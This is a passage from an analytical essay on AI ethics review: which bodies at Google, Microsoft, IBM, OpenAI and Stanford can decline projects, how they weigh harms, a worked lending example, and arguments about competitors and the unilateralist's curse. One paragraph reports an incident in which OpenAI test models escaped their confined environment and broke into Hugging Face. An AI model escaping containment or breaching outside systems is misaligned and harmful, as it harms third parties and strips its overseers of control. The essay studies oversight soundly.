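- a Responsible Innovation team, which ran daily operations and made the first assessment of each case. It included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists, user researchers and lawyers, some of them part-time;
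- a group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, who supplied technical and business knowledge;
- a council of senior executives, later called the Advanced Technology Review Council, for the hardest cases and for decisions that affected several products.

Google Cloud ran two further committees of its own. One reviewed deals with customers and turned down the lending project. The other reviewed the unit's products, including the tool that labelled emotions in photographs. Both could refer cases they couldn't settle to the executives' council. This arrangement involves people who know the product and leaves the most contested decisions to executives with the authority to enforce them. Those executives are also responsible for Google's revenue, and no outsider has a vote.

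In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents the move as a milestone in the maturity of its governance. Managers tend to take a compliance office seriously, but compliance staff are used to asking whether something is permitted, and ethics review is meant to go further. Google split the team up in 2024.

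Microsoft separates general advice from casework. Its Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leaders and regularly invites engineers to its working groups. Individual cases go to the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Uses programme. Staff there give guidance on familiar cases, and a panel from several disciplines takes the new or difficult ones, such as the voice-copying software.

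IBM has a central AI Ethics Board, which a privacy executive and a researcher in AI ethics co-chaired in its early years. Each business unit also has a "focal point", an employee who answers colleagues' questions, handles low-risk projects and passes the rest to the board. This arrangement lets the board gather information from a very large company with few resources. Its success depends on how well the focal points can recognise a difficult case and whether they are willing to annoy the unit they work in.

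These bodies have all turned down paying customers or held back products, so an internal body without legal independence can decline projects, but only for as long as management wants it to.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders studies the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains after safeguards. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

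The advisory group is fairly weak by design. Leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't stop a release or delay one by taking its time. But OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, subject to limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect colleagues to find out.

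Any real power to stop a release against management's wishes lies with OpenAI's board committee. The company formed an earlier version in 2024 that could only make recommendations and included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that in September 2024 OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include Altman and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the new committee's chair.

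### The committee's power to halt a release

A year later this power gained some legal backing. OpenAI's nonprofit parent wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits on the public's behalf, reviewed the plan, and each asked for commitments in return for not objecting.

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It may do this even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the state's conditions. Several other terms in the California memorandum support it:

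- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- On those subjects the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
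- The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

For releases, this amounts to a binding veto. It is firmer than anything at Google, Microsoft or IBM, because OpenAI can't quietly abolish it and a California court can hear disputes about the memorandum. But Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, and he declined to say whether the committee had ever used them.

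In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more information had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, quotes his testimony and counts OpenAI as compliant on this point. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two requests that met no resistance also don't show what would happen if the committee and the chief executive seriously disagreed about an important launch.

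The campaign has more doubts about the committee's capacity. All its members are part-time, and in September the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them oversee the corporation. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The memorandum required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, but OpenAI had not named one about a month before that deadline. The company has also not published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders cannot say exactly what counts as a matter of "safety and security".

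That gap matters because some of the most serious harm can happen before there is a release to halt. In July 2026 OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. Only a broad approval right would cover a decision like that. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. California's attorney general, who had negotiated the memorandum, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

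OpenAI has been slow to update its written rules. The 2025 framework predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to require safeguards, yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to it for how the company decides on deployment. In August the company started preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November OpenAI wrote that the determinations in its new stage-by-stage safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which is weak wording for such an important safeguard because it doesn't make the review mandatory.

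### Which projects reach the reviewers

A review body can decline only the projects that are brought to it. The simplest system is to let teams ask for a review, and some do. Researchers at Google who had built a dataset for measuring gender bias in translation applied for a review and also asked for fairness testing. But teams that volunteer are probably the ones that were already careful.

Microsoft's written rules therefore require staff to report a system if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (a loan or a job, for instance), injure someone physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. An engineer can apply these tests without training in ethics, but they rely on the engineer to imagine what might go wrong and on the engineer's manager not to discourage a report.

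For dangerous abilities, OpenAI goes by the kind of system. Its 2025 framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only staff will use it;
- any big change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
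- minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI normally exempts smaller models that it derives from one it has already cleared. If it isn't clear whether a model is covered, the advisory group decides. This is better than leaving the decision to the project team, which has a stake in the answer.

Rules won't catch every problem, so companies also need a way for people to report concerns. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the framework. By 2022 Google had trained 423 volunteers in 98 offices to spot fairness and human rights issues in its products.

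### When to submit, and with what information

Companies can review a project early and again later, when they know more about it. Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, a team writes an impact assessment while it is working out what the product is for, and has it approved before development starts. The team updates the assessment every year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each new stage of release. A review only at the start would miss the common case in which a product gradually takes on uses, over two or three years, that nobody had proposed.

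The information a submission should contain depends on the kind of review. For a proposed use, reviewers need to know who the customer is, what the system will decide or recommend, whose data it learns from and who could be worse off because of it. For each product and deal, Google's reviewers worked through best-case and worst-case scenarios and judged the scale, severity and likelihood of each.

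For a powerful model, OpenAI's teams prepare a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities and anything that affects how to read them. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. If the model crosses a threshold, the teams also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur and matches each one to a safeguard. It also includes evidence that the safeguards work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information.

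The people who write these documents usually want the project to go ahead, which is a weakness in all of them. Even an honest team that has worked on something for a year will naturally describe its benefits in detail and its risks in general terms. The advisory group can ask independent experts for their opinion, which helps. Reviewers could also ask the team for the strongest reason against the project, then ask someone who doesn't work on it the same question.

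### Separating routine cases from hard ones

Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses alone now average nearly nine a week, too many for any panel of senior people to discuss properly, so sorting is necessary.

OpenAI sorts models mainly by test score. It runs automated tests on each model and sets in advance, for each test, a score that suggests a dangerous ability. If the model stays below these scores, the advisory group may conclude that no further action is needed. If the results are worrying or unclear, the group can order a "deep dive", in which human experts try to draw out the dangerous behaviour or outside laboratories run slower and more expensive studies. OpenAI also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly.

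Reviewers sort uses of AI by comparing them with earlier cases, because there is no ready-made score to rank them by. Google's reviewers consulted a growing collection of case studies, to which employees on an ethics fellowship added fictional future scenarios. A precedent can settle many cases. For example, after Google Cloud's committee adopted its policy on creditworthiness, a salesperson with a new lending client already knew the committee's answer. A case should go to the senior reviewers if it has no close precedent or if the harm would be severe or hard to undo.

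A junior reviewer sorting cases may wrongly mark one as routine, and nobody will see the mistake. The senior body can easily check for this by reviewing a random sample of routine approvals in full every few months. If it would have decided many of them differently, the sorting rules are too loose.

### Stanford ties review to money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review brings in projects by holding back grants until researchers have completed the review. Applicants to the university's AI funding programme attach a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. The programme first chooses on merit which proposals it would like to fund. A panel of academics from different fields then reads the statements for those proposals and sends the researchers questions or suggestions where it sees a problem.

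When a grant is released only after ethical review, nobody has to decide whether a project is sensitive enough to submit, and researchers who forget to submit one don't get the money. The review takes place after proposals are selected for funding and before work starts, so the panel doesn't spend time on proposals that would have failed anyway, and researchers can still change the design easily.

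The first year's results are encouraging but limited. More than half of the researchers who answered Bernstein and colleagues' survey said the review had influenced their project's design, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. But they had just received funding, and the survey had no comparison group of similar projects without a review. The review was also meant to improve projects, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would stop one.

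A company could use its budget in the same way. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, which somebody has to approve. If that person won't approve it without a decision from the review body, no team can train such a model without a review. This wouldn't catch a salesperson who offers an existing model to a new kind of customer, since that needs no new money, but the company can check for a review before it signs the contract.

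## Deciding whether a project should be declined

Members of a review body need some way to tell a project they should decline from one they merely dislike, but there is little guidance. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, the outline of a conference discussion, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) asked whether an engineer should decide purely on intuition and what could help the engineer defend the decision to superiors, but left both questions open. Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed people who work on AI systems for *To Build or Not to Build?*, and most respondents described no process for deciding whether to build.

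Companies' own practice and the research literature suggest six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Has the company already ruled out this purpose?
2. Does the system work well enough to justify any risk?
3. How large is the harm, how likely is it, how often would it happen, and who would bear it?
4. Can safeguards reduce the harm, and can anyone undo it afterwards?
5. Would a simpler means do the job?
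6. What harm follows from not building?

The order saves work. A project with a forbidden purpose needs no risk estimate, and neither does a system that can't do its job.

### Forbidden purposes

A list of forbidden purposes is useful because reviewers don't have to weigh the benefits of a listed use against its harms. If a company has ruled out weapons, its review body can decline a weapons project without considering how much the contract is worth.

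Judging a project by its purpose is difficult because the purpose depends partly on how it is described. Project Maven's stated purpose was to sort video, and a customer who wants something forbidden is unlikely to say so. Under Google's principles, reviewers therefore considered likely uses as well as the main one, including how easily somebody could adapt a product to a harmful use, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). They also considered whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom system. The distinction makes sense because a team building a custom system has read the customer's specification and can't plausibly claim it didn't know the intended use.

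A purpose belongs on the list only if the company would refuse it whatever the benefits. Google's entry on overall harm didn't meet this standard, because reviewers had to weigh a project's benefits against its risks to decide whether the entry applied.

### Does the system work?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who debate the ethics of AI too often assume that a product does what its seller promises. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so even a small risk is too much. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one person it accused had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority ran a trial of facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100%, then went ahead with the programme anyway. The main fault in both systems was that they didn't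 work, which a fairness audit would have missed.

Raji and colleagues sorted reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures that appear only in use, and false claims about what a product can do. Impossible tasks matter most when a project is still a proposal, because more money or skill won't make them possible. Some are impossible in principle. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a photo of a face, though there is no good reason to think a face contains that information. Others are impossible in practice because nobody has the data. To predict where crime will happen, a police force would need accurate records of where it has happened, but its records reflect what victims chose to report and where officers chose to patrol. AI models have improved enormously since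 2022, which helps with engineering mistakes but not with tasks for which the information doesn't exist.

A system can also work well at the wrong task. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman suggest asking whether a technology solves the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. One of their examples is a carbon calculator that correctly shows that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one, but leaves out battery disposal and the option of buying a bicycle. Credit scoring can have the same problem, because a lender wants to know who will repay, but a model trained on past lending decisions learns to predict whom loan officers approved.

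For a finished system, the reviewer should ask for test results from the kind of place where people will use it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model from the software company Epic, and an outside evaluation later found that it did poorly in other hospital settings. General-purpose models are harder to judge because they have no single purpose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) adds that some of their faults may appear only in real use, so even good test results can't rule them out. A reviewer can still ask whether the model works for each proposed use.

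Engineers may well side with the reviewer at this stage. Chappidi and Singh collected 17 projects that practitioners had abandoned or thought their organisation should have abandoned. Technical problems were among the reasons to abandon 14 of them, and ethical concerns were among the reasons for only 3. The sample is small and the participants volunteered, but it suggests that a reviewer who asks whether a system works will often be raising a doubt the team already has. These doubts tended to surface late. One team had trouble finding reliable answers to check its model against, but carried on until it realised that a colleague's favoured method "was not scientifically rigorous".

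A working system isn't therefore a good one. A face scanner for tracking dissidents does more damage if it works.

### Measuring the harm

In 2022 Google updated its method for assessing risk. Its reviewers treat risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Google gives no units, but magnitude presumably means how bad one occurrence would be, likelihood means the chance of the harm each time someone uses the system, and frequency means how often people use the system.

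Suppose a photo tool gives an insulting result once in every 10,000 uses, and people use it a million times a day. That produces about 100 insulting results a day. If a medical tool gives a dangerous answer to one patient in 10,000, and 1,000 patients use it each day, a dangerous answer occurs about once every ten days. The photo tool causes a thousand times as many incidents, but the medical tool carries the larger risk if a dangerous answer is more than a thousand times as bad as an insult, which it probably is.

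Google's reviewers use this to estimate the inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the residual risk. Google's document defines only inherent risk, but the distinction is standard in risk management, and reviewers need both figures. The public is exposed to the residual risk, so a decision to approve should depend mainly on that. The inherent risk indicates how much depends on the safeguards. Imagine two projects that would each cause 10 injuries a year with safeguards. Without them, one would cause 12 and the other 10,000. If the safeguards are only half as effective as expected, the first project will cause 11 injuries a year and the second about 5,000.

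A safeguard usually addresses only one harm. Google's reviewers worried that its image generators, Parti and Imagen, would produce fake pictures of real people, so at first the company blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing classifier could reliably detect faces in generated images. Google relaxed the rule to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. The new rule reduced the danger of deepfakes but did not address stereotypes, such as Imagen's tendency to give people lighter skin, and Google decided not to release Imagen to the public without further safeguards.

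Other safeguards have little effect in practice. Idaho used a faulty formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. People could appeal, but Raji and colleagues recount that the officials who handled appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's result. Before counting an appeals process as a safeguard, a reviewer should find out whether the people who run it can overrule the system.

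Reviewers also need to know whether anyone can undo the harm. A lender can reconsider a mistaken refusal if the applicant learns of it and complains, but nobody can recall a fake recording of a candidate that spreads the night before an election. Google's formula has no separate term for this. Reviewers could give permanent harms a higher magnitude, but it is probably better to ask for more evidence about them, because a small trial is a sensible way to learn about mistakes only when the company can put them right.

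### Where multiplying fails

The formula requires a likelihood, and a new product often has no record to take one from. Two honest reviewers may guess one in a thousand and one in a million, in which case their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand. It is more useful to work out how low the chance of failure must be for the project to be worth doing. If the project would bring $10 million in benefits and a failure would cost $10 billion, the chance must be below one in a thousand. The reviewers don't need to know the exact chance, but somebody has to give them good reason to think it is below that figure. If nobody can, they should decline or postpone the project.

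Multiplying also implies that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. Suppose a face scanner saves a million travellers one minute each and sends one innocent person to prison for a year. A million minutes is nearly two years, so the scanner saves more time than the prisoner loses. Hardly anyone would accept this trade, because people have a right not to go to prison for the convenience of others. For harms like this, a reviewer should first set a limit, then compare the projects that stay within it.

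It is hard to say which interests deserve that protection. If the list is long and no violations are allowed, nothing will get built, because almost any system will eventually wrong somebody. Courts, for example, sometimes convict innocent people, but societies still keep them. A more workable limit would require the company to take every reasonable precaution against the wrong and to give its victims a real remedy.

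A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. The total is the same whether a thousand people lose $10 each or one person loses $10,000, but most of the thousand will barely notice, while the one person may lose a home. This matters a lot for AI systems because a model tends to repeat the same mistake about the same kind of person.

### Simpler means and the harm of not building

Baumer and Silberman say designers should ask whether an "equally viable" approach exists that uses little technology or none. They discuss a proposal to put temperature sensors in a garden to help the owner decide where to plant tomatoes and greens. Gardeners have made that decision for centuries without sensors, and the owner could ask a neighbour. Sensors also need maintenance and eventually become toxic waste.

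The word "equally" is important because a simple method that does the job badly is not a real alternative. But AI companies are likely to neglect the question of whether a simpler method would work as well, because their salespeople don't earn a commission when a customer buys a thermometer instead. Baumer and Silberman had built computer systems themselves, and one of their recommendations was "Don't Stop Building".

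Under Google's framework, reviewers also consider the harm of not launching. A tool that helps doctors diagnose a disease may raise concerns about fairness or privacy, but patients are already suffering from late diagnoses. The right comparison is with what happens now. If loan officers are biased, even a biased credit model might be an improvement.

Reviewers should count a benefit only if people wouldn't get it otherwise, which depends partly on whether a competitor would supply it. They should also require the same quality of evidence for benefits as for harms.

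### Google's test for surveillance

Surveillance raises most of these difficulties at once, and in 2022 Google tried out a separate test for it. The company worked with Business for Social Responsibility, which specialises in human rights in business, and settled on four norms that any acceptable use must meet: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Roughly, the surveillance must have a proper aim and a legal basis, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim, and the intrusion must be proportionate to it. The review has three steps.

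1. Review the end use. Reviewers ask whether the surveillance is targeted, mass or indiscriminate, whether it takes place at home, at work or in public, and what data it collects.
2. Review the user. Different considerations apply to a government, a company and an individual. An emergency can also change the answer, as when governments traced people's contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic.
3. Determine the impacts and choose safeguards. Some prevent misuse, such as a contract that makes face blurring compulsory. Others limit the damage, such as training for operators, or track it, such as regular checks by an independent organisation.

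Google applied the test to Dynamic World, which uses satellite images to map land use in near real time, and concluded that the social benefit outweighed the potential harm. That was a fairly easy case. A harder one arose when a California police agency wanted to scan the face of every driver its officers pulled over, and Microsoft turned the request down. The officers using the software would have the power to arrest people. Blurring faces would defeat the purpose, and training officers wouldn't make the software better at recognising women and minorities. The need for the scans also looks weak, since an officer can usually ask for a driving licence.

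The four norms would probably rule that project out, but the three steps alone might not, because the last step is about choosing safeguards and none includes a point at which the reviewer should decline the project.

### A worked example

In this fictional example, a lender receives 1,000,000 loan applications a year and wants to replace its present method with an AI tool. The tool would grant 30,000 sound loans a year that the present method refuses. It would also wrongly refuse 12,000 applicants whom the present method accepts, and 9,000 of those belong to a minority group that submits 100,000 of the applications. Nobody knows who would get the additional loans, so the table divides them between the groups in proportion to their applications.

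| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| New wrongful refusals | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of the group wrongly refused | 9% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| New sound loans | 3,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Net change in sound loans | −6,000 | +24,000 | +18,000 |

A reviewer who looks only at the total would approve the tool, because 18,000 more people a year get loans they can repay. This assumes that losing a loan is exactly as bad as gaining one is good. If losing one is more than two and a half times as bad, the harm outweighs the benefit. Under Google's principles, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded them in July, benefits should "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a ratio of 2.5 to 1 meets that standard.

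A reviewer who asks whether any group ends up worse off would decline, because the minority loses a net 6,000 loans a year. To break even, it would need 9,000 of the new loans, or 30% of them, but it makes only 10% of the applications. A reviewer who believes that applicants have a right to equal treatment would also decline, whatever the totals, because the tool is 27 times as likely to wrong a minority applicant as any other applicant.

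Yet the tool might pass a common audit. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring software concentrate on the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group accepted most often. Suppose the present method approves 60% of each group and nothing else changes. The tool would then approve 54% of the minority and about 63% of everyone else. The ratio is 86%, so the tool would pass, even though it wrongly refuses nine in every 100 minority applicants.

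The engineers might offer to even out the errors, so that the tool wrongly refuses 1.2% of each group. This would remove the discrimination but leave 12,000 people a year without loans they should have had. *What I Won't Build* (Tatman, 2020), a talk to language researchers, puts the question of whether a system should be built at all ahead of reducing differences in accuracy between groups. The reviewer has to ask that question here too, although the answer might still be yes.

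All these verdicts also depend on the figure of 12,000, which is the hardest to check. The lender will find out whether the 30,000 new borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent them money. If the tool wrongly refused 27,000 minority applicants rather than 9,000, the net gain would vanish, and the lender might never see this in its own accounts.

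As a safeguard, however, the lender could keep its present method and refuse only applicants who fail both the tool's assessment and its present one. None of the 12,000 would then lose a loan, and the 30,000 would still get theirs. The lender would pay for both methods and would still make whatever bad loans the tool could have prevented. On these numbers, approving the project on this condition is better for applicants than approving it unconditionally or declining it. If the lender rejects the condition, the developer should decline.

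### What four review bodies decided

Real committees made the decisions Reuters reported in 2021, and they had much less tidy information. The reasons are the ones the companies' own managers gave in interviews.

Google Cloud's committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers refused the lending project after weeks of discussion. The client had argued that AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods, but the committee based its decision mainly on who would be harmed. It also had no safeguard it trusted. In its policy on such deals, it told staff that "we are not in a position to deploy solutions", according to Claims Journal.

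Google's council of senior executives decided to hold back new emotion-reading services. They reasoned that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so guessing at emotions could be insensitive. But if that is true, many of the guesses will also be wrong, and the system doesn't work. Raji and colleagues raise much the same objection when they give emotion detection as an example of an impossible task, writing that people who claim to do it "incorrectly assume universality across cultures and contexts". Google could have refused on that ground alone, without predicting who would take offence.

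IBM's board of about 20 department leaders turned down the fever-detecting cameras because manual checks would do the job without putting photographs in an AI database. This reasoning is close to Baumer and Silberman's question about whether a low-tech alternative would be equally viable, though manual checks may not have been. Early in the pandemic, a person taking temperatures at a door had to stand near people who might be infectious, and IBM didn't mention that risk in its stated reasons.

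Microsoft's panel spent most of its two years weighing a difficult tradeoff. Software that copies a voice can give impaired people their speech back, but it can also make a politician appear to say things they never said. The panel included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. It approved the software on condition that someone verifies the consent of the person whose voice it copies, which directly addresses the main danger.

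### Were the decisions consistent?

The four bodies gave different kinds of reasons, which is acceptable because a project has to fail on only one ground. Microsoft's approval of voice copying is fairly consistent with Google's refusal of the lending project. Misuse of a copied voice usually starts with a customer who lacks permission, and a company can screen its customers. The bias in a lending model comes from the data, so screening the lender would not remove it.

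Google's decision on emotion labels is harder to defend. It blocked the 13 new labels but left the original four, which include sorrow, available during a review. If cultures read faces differently, the objection to the new labels applies to sorrow as well. Google may have had grounds for the distinction, since some psychologists believe that people recognise a few basic expressions almost everywhere, and customers already relied on the old labels, but it gave neither of these reasons.

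The companies also differed in how they considered the harm of not building a system. Microsoft's panel considered the people who would get their voices back. Google's managers hoped that credit tools would eventually bring more people into the financial system, but they described no comparison between the proposed model and the loan officers already making these decisions. The 2022 framework includes a question about the harm of not launching, which might have led the committee to ask for that comparison. The committee might still have refused, because a model sold to many lenders can repeat the same mistake at all of them, while biased staff affect only their own office.

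Barocas and colleagues asked how such decisions could take everyone affected into account. All four bodies consisted of company managers and specialists, and none of the companies described asking loan applicants or people with speech impairments for their views. A committee that declines a project to protect marginalised groups ought to find out whether those groups want that protection.

Google's reviewers rely on precedents, which the company's *The AI Principles Review Process* compares to case law. Precedents make later decisions more consistent only if the committee records the reason for each decision along with the result. For example, a rule against deals about creditworthiness, recorded without its reason, would block a harmless tool that catches typing errors on loan forms. The reason for the rule is that a model trained on unfair decisions will repeat them. That concern doesn't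 apply to the form-checking tool, but it does apply to software for choosing tenants or job applicants, which the rule doesn't cover.

Recording the reason for declining a project also makes it easier to tell later whether the company had a good reason to change its mind. In 2022 Google did not let its image generators produce photorealistic faces. By 2023 it had agreed to allow them, subject to strict testing and filters, because they could help small businesses and creators. Better safeguards may explain the change, but so may competition, since Google's staff had complained during the earlier tests that similar models from other companies already allowed images of people.

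## Taking account of what competitors will do

Many reviewers hear the argument that if their company doesn't do something, somebody else will. Google's staff made this argument when they complained that other companies' image generators already showed people. It depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same thing if the company refused.

One argument for going ahead is that a company should judge a project by the difference it makes. If a competitor would build the same thing anyway, most of the harm would still happen, so refusing would prevent little. If the competitor is also more careless, refusing would make things worse, so on this view the company should build it.

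### Working out the difference a refusal makes

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 10. If the company refuses, there is an 80% chance that a rival will build the same thing. If the rival's safeguards are equally good, the expected harm after a refusal is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8, so refusing prevents only 2 units of expected harm rather than 10. If the rival's version has a 15% chance of causing the harm, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.15 × 100, or 12, and refusing makes things worse. Refusing makes things worse whenever the rival's risk is above 12.5%, which is only slightly higher than the company's own 10%.

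The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival stays out if the company builds. That is usually true of a contract with one customer, who needs only one supplier, but not of a general-purpose model, because the market has room for several. If the careless rival has an 80% chance of building whatever the company does, the company would add 10 units of harm to the rival's 12 by building, so refusing is clearly better.

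A refusal may also persuade some competitors to hold back, or it may delay the product until people are better prepared for it. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. In it, the rival has an 80% chance of building the product unless the row gives another figure.

| Assumption | Expected harm if the company builds | Expected harm if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| An equally careful rival steps in | 10 | 8 |
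| A careless rival (15% risk) steps in | 10 | 12 |
| The careless rival builds whatever the company does | 22 | 12 |
| The refusal cuts the careless rival's chance of building to 60% | 10 | 9 |
| The careless rival builds later, when the harm would be only 60 units | 10 | 7.2 |

The table leaves out benefits. If the project would also bring 15 units of benefit, whoever builds it, refusing loses a fifth of them, or 3 units, which is more than the 2 units of harm it prevents when the rival is equally careful. But if a competitor would probably build the product anyway, the company adds less benefit by building it, just as it prevents less harm by refusing. A company can't consistently claim both that the world badly needs its product and that a competitor would have supplied the same thing within months.

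The figure of 80% is also an estimate, and the people who want to build have a reason to guess high. A reviewer can ask them which rival would do the work, whether it has the data and staff, whether it has bid for the work, and how long it would take. If they can't name a rival, the reviewer should give the argument little weight.

### Whether it matters who does the harm

The sums also give equal weight to harm a company causes and harm it fails to prevent, an assumption philosophers have debated for decades. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and a young family, who can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that the research will continue without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

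George faces a careless rival who is almost certain to take the job if he refuses it. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should easily conclude that George should accept. Bernard Williams disagreed. He thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make his life his own. He argued that a moral theory leaves no room for George's integrity if it requires him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results.

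Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results. In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he argued that people use this excuse far too often because they overlook small contributions and side effects, such as the example they set. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts, in proportion to its size. But if someone else really would do exactly the same thing, and there are no side effects, he doubted that refusing achieves much beyond keeping one's own hands clean.

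Bernard Williams's argument, like the argument from conscience, applies better to an engineer than to a company. AI developers are more like Glover's bandits. Five companies can each say truthfully that their own model adds little to the total danger, even though together they create a danger that nobody would accept from a single company.

Whether a competitor's willingness to take on a project should affect a company's decision probably depends on the kind of harm. If the project itself wrongs somebody, as when a company builds a face scanner that a government will use to arrest dissidents, a competitor's willingness to build it is a poor excuse. A burglar is still guilty even if someone else would have robbed the same house. If the project adds to a risk that others are already creating, and the company would take precautions that they would skip, the consequences of going ahead should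 count for more.

### The unilateralist's curse

Companies have to estimate how harmful a project would be, and they can honestly disagree. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen when many parties can each do it alone, because the party most optimistic about its effects goes ahead.

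Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Five companies each estimate this value, and each releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A company's estimate is positive only if it errs by more than one standard deviation in the optimistic direction, which happens 16% of the time. Each company therefore has an 84% chance of correctly deciding against release, but the chance that all five do so is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. This leaves a 58% chance that at least one company releases the model.

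If one of the five refuses on principle, the chance that at least one of the other four releases is still 50%. A lone refusal therefore reduces the chance of release by only 8 percentage points, which is broadly consistent with the replaceability argument. But a company that favours release also has a reason to hesitate, because the highest of the five estimates averages about +0.16 even though the true value is −1. A company that is the only one in favour should suspect that it has made the largest error.

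Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which asks each party to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do it:

- The companies can share their evidence and reasoning. If they averaged their five estimates, a harmful release would follow only about 1% of the time.
- Each company can correct its own estimate, remembering that its decision matters only if the others have held back. In this example, a company that released only when its estimate exceeded about 0.8 would be doing its part to bring the group's risk back down to 16%.
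- They can defer to the group, for example by following a majority, or to an institution with the authority to decide. A majority of the five would wrongly favour release about 3% of the time.

The higher bar of 0.8 does little harm when a release would be good. If the true value were +1, at least one of the five would still release more than 98% of the time.

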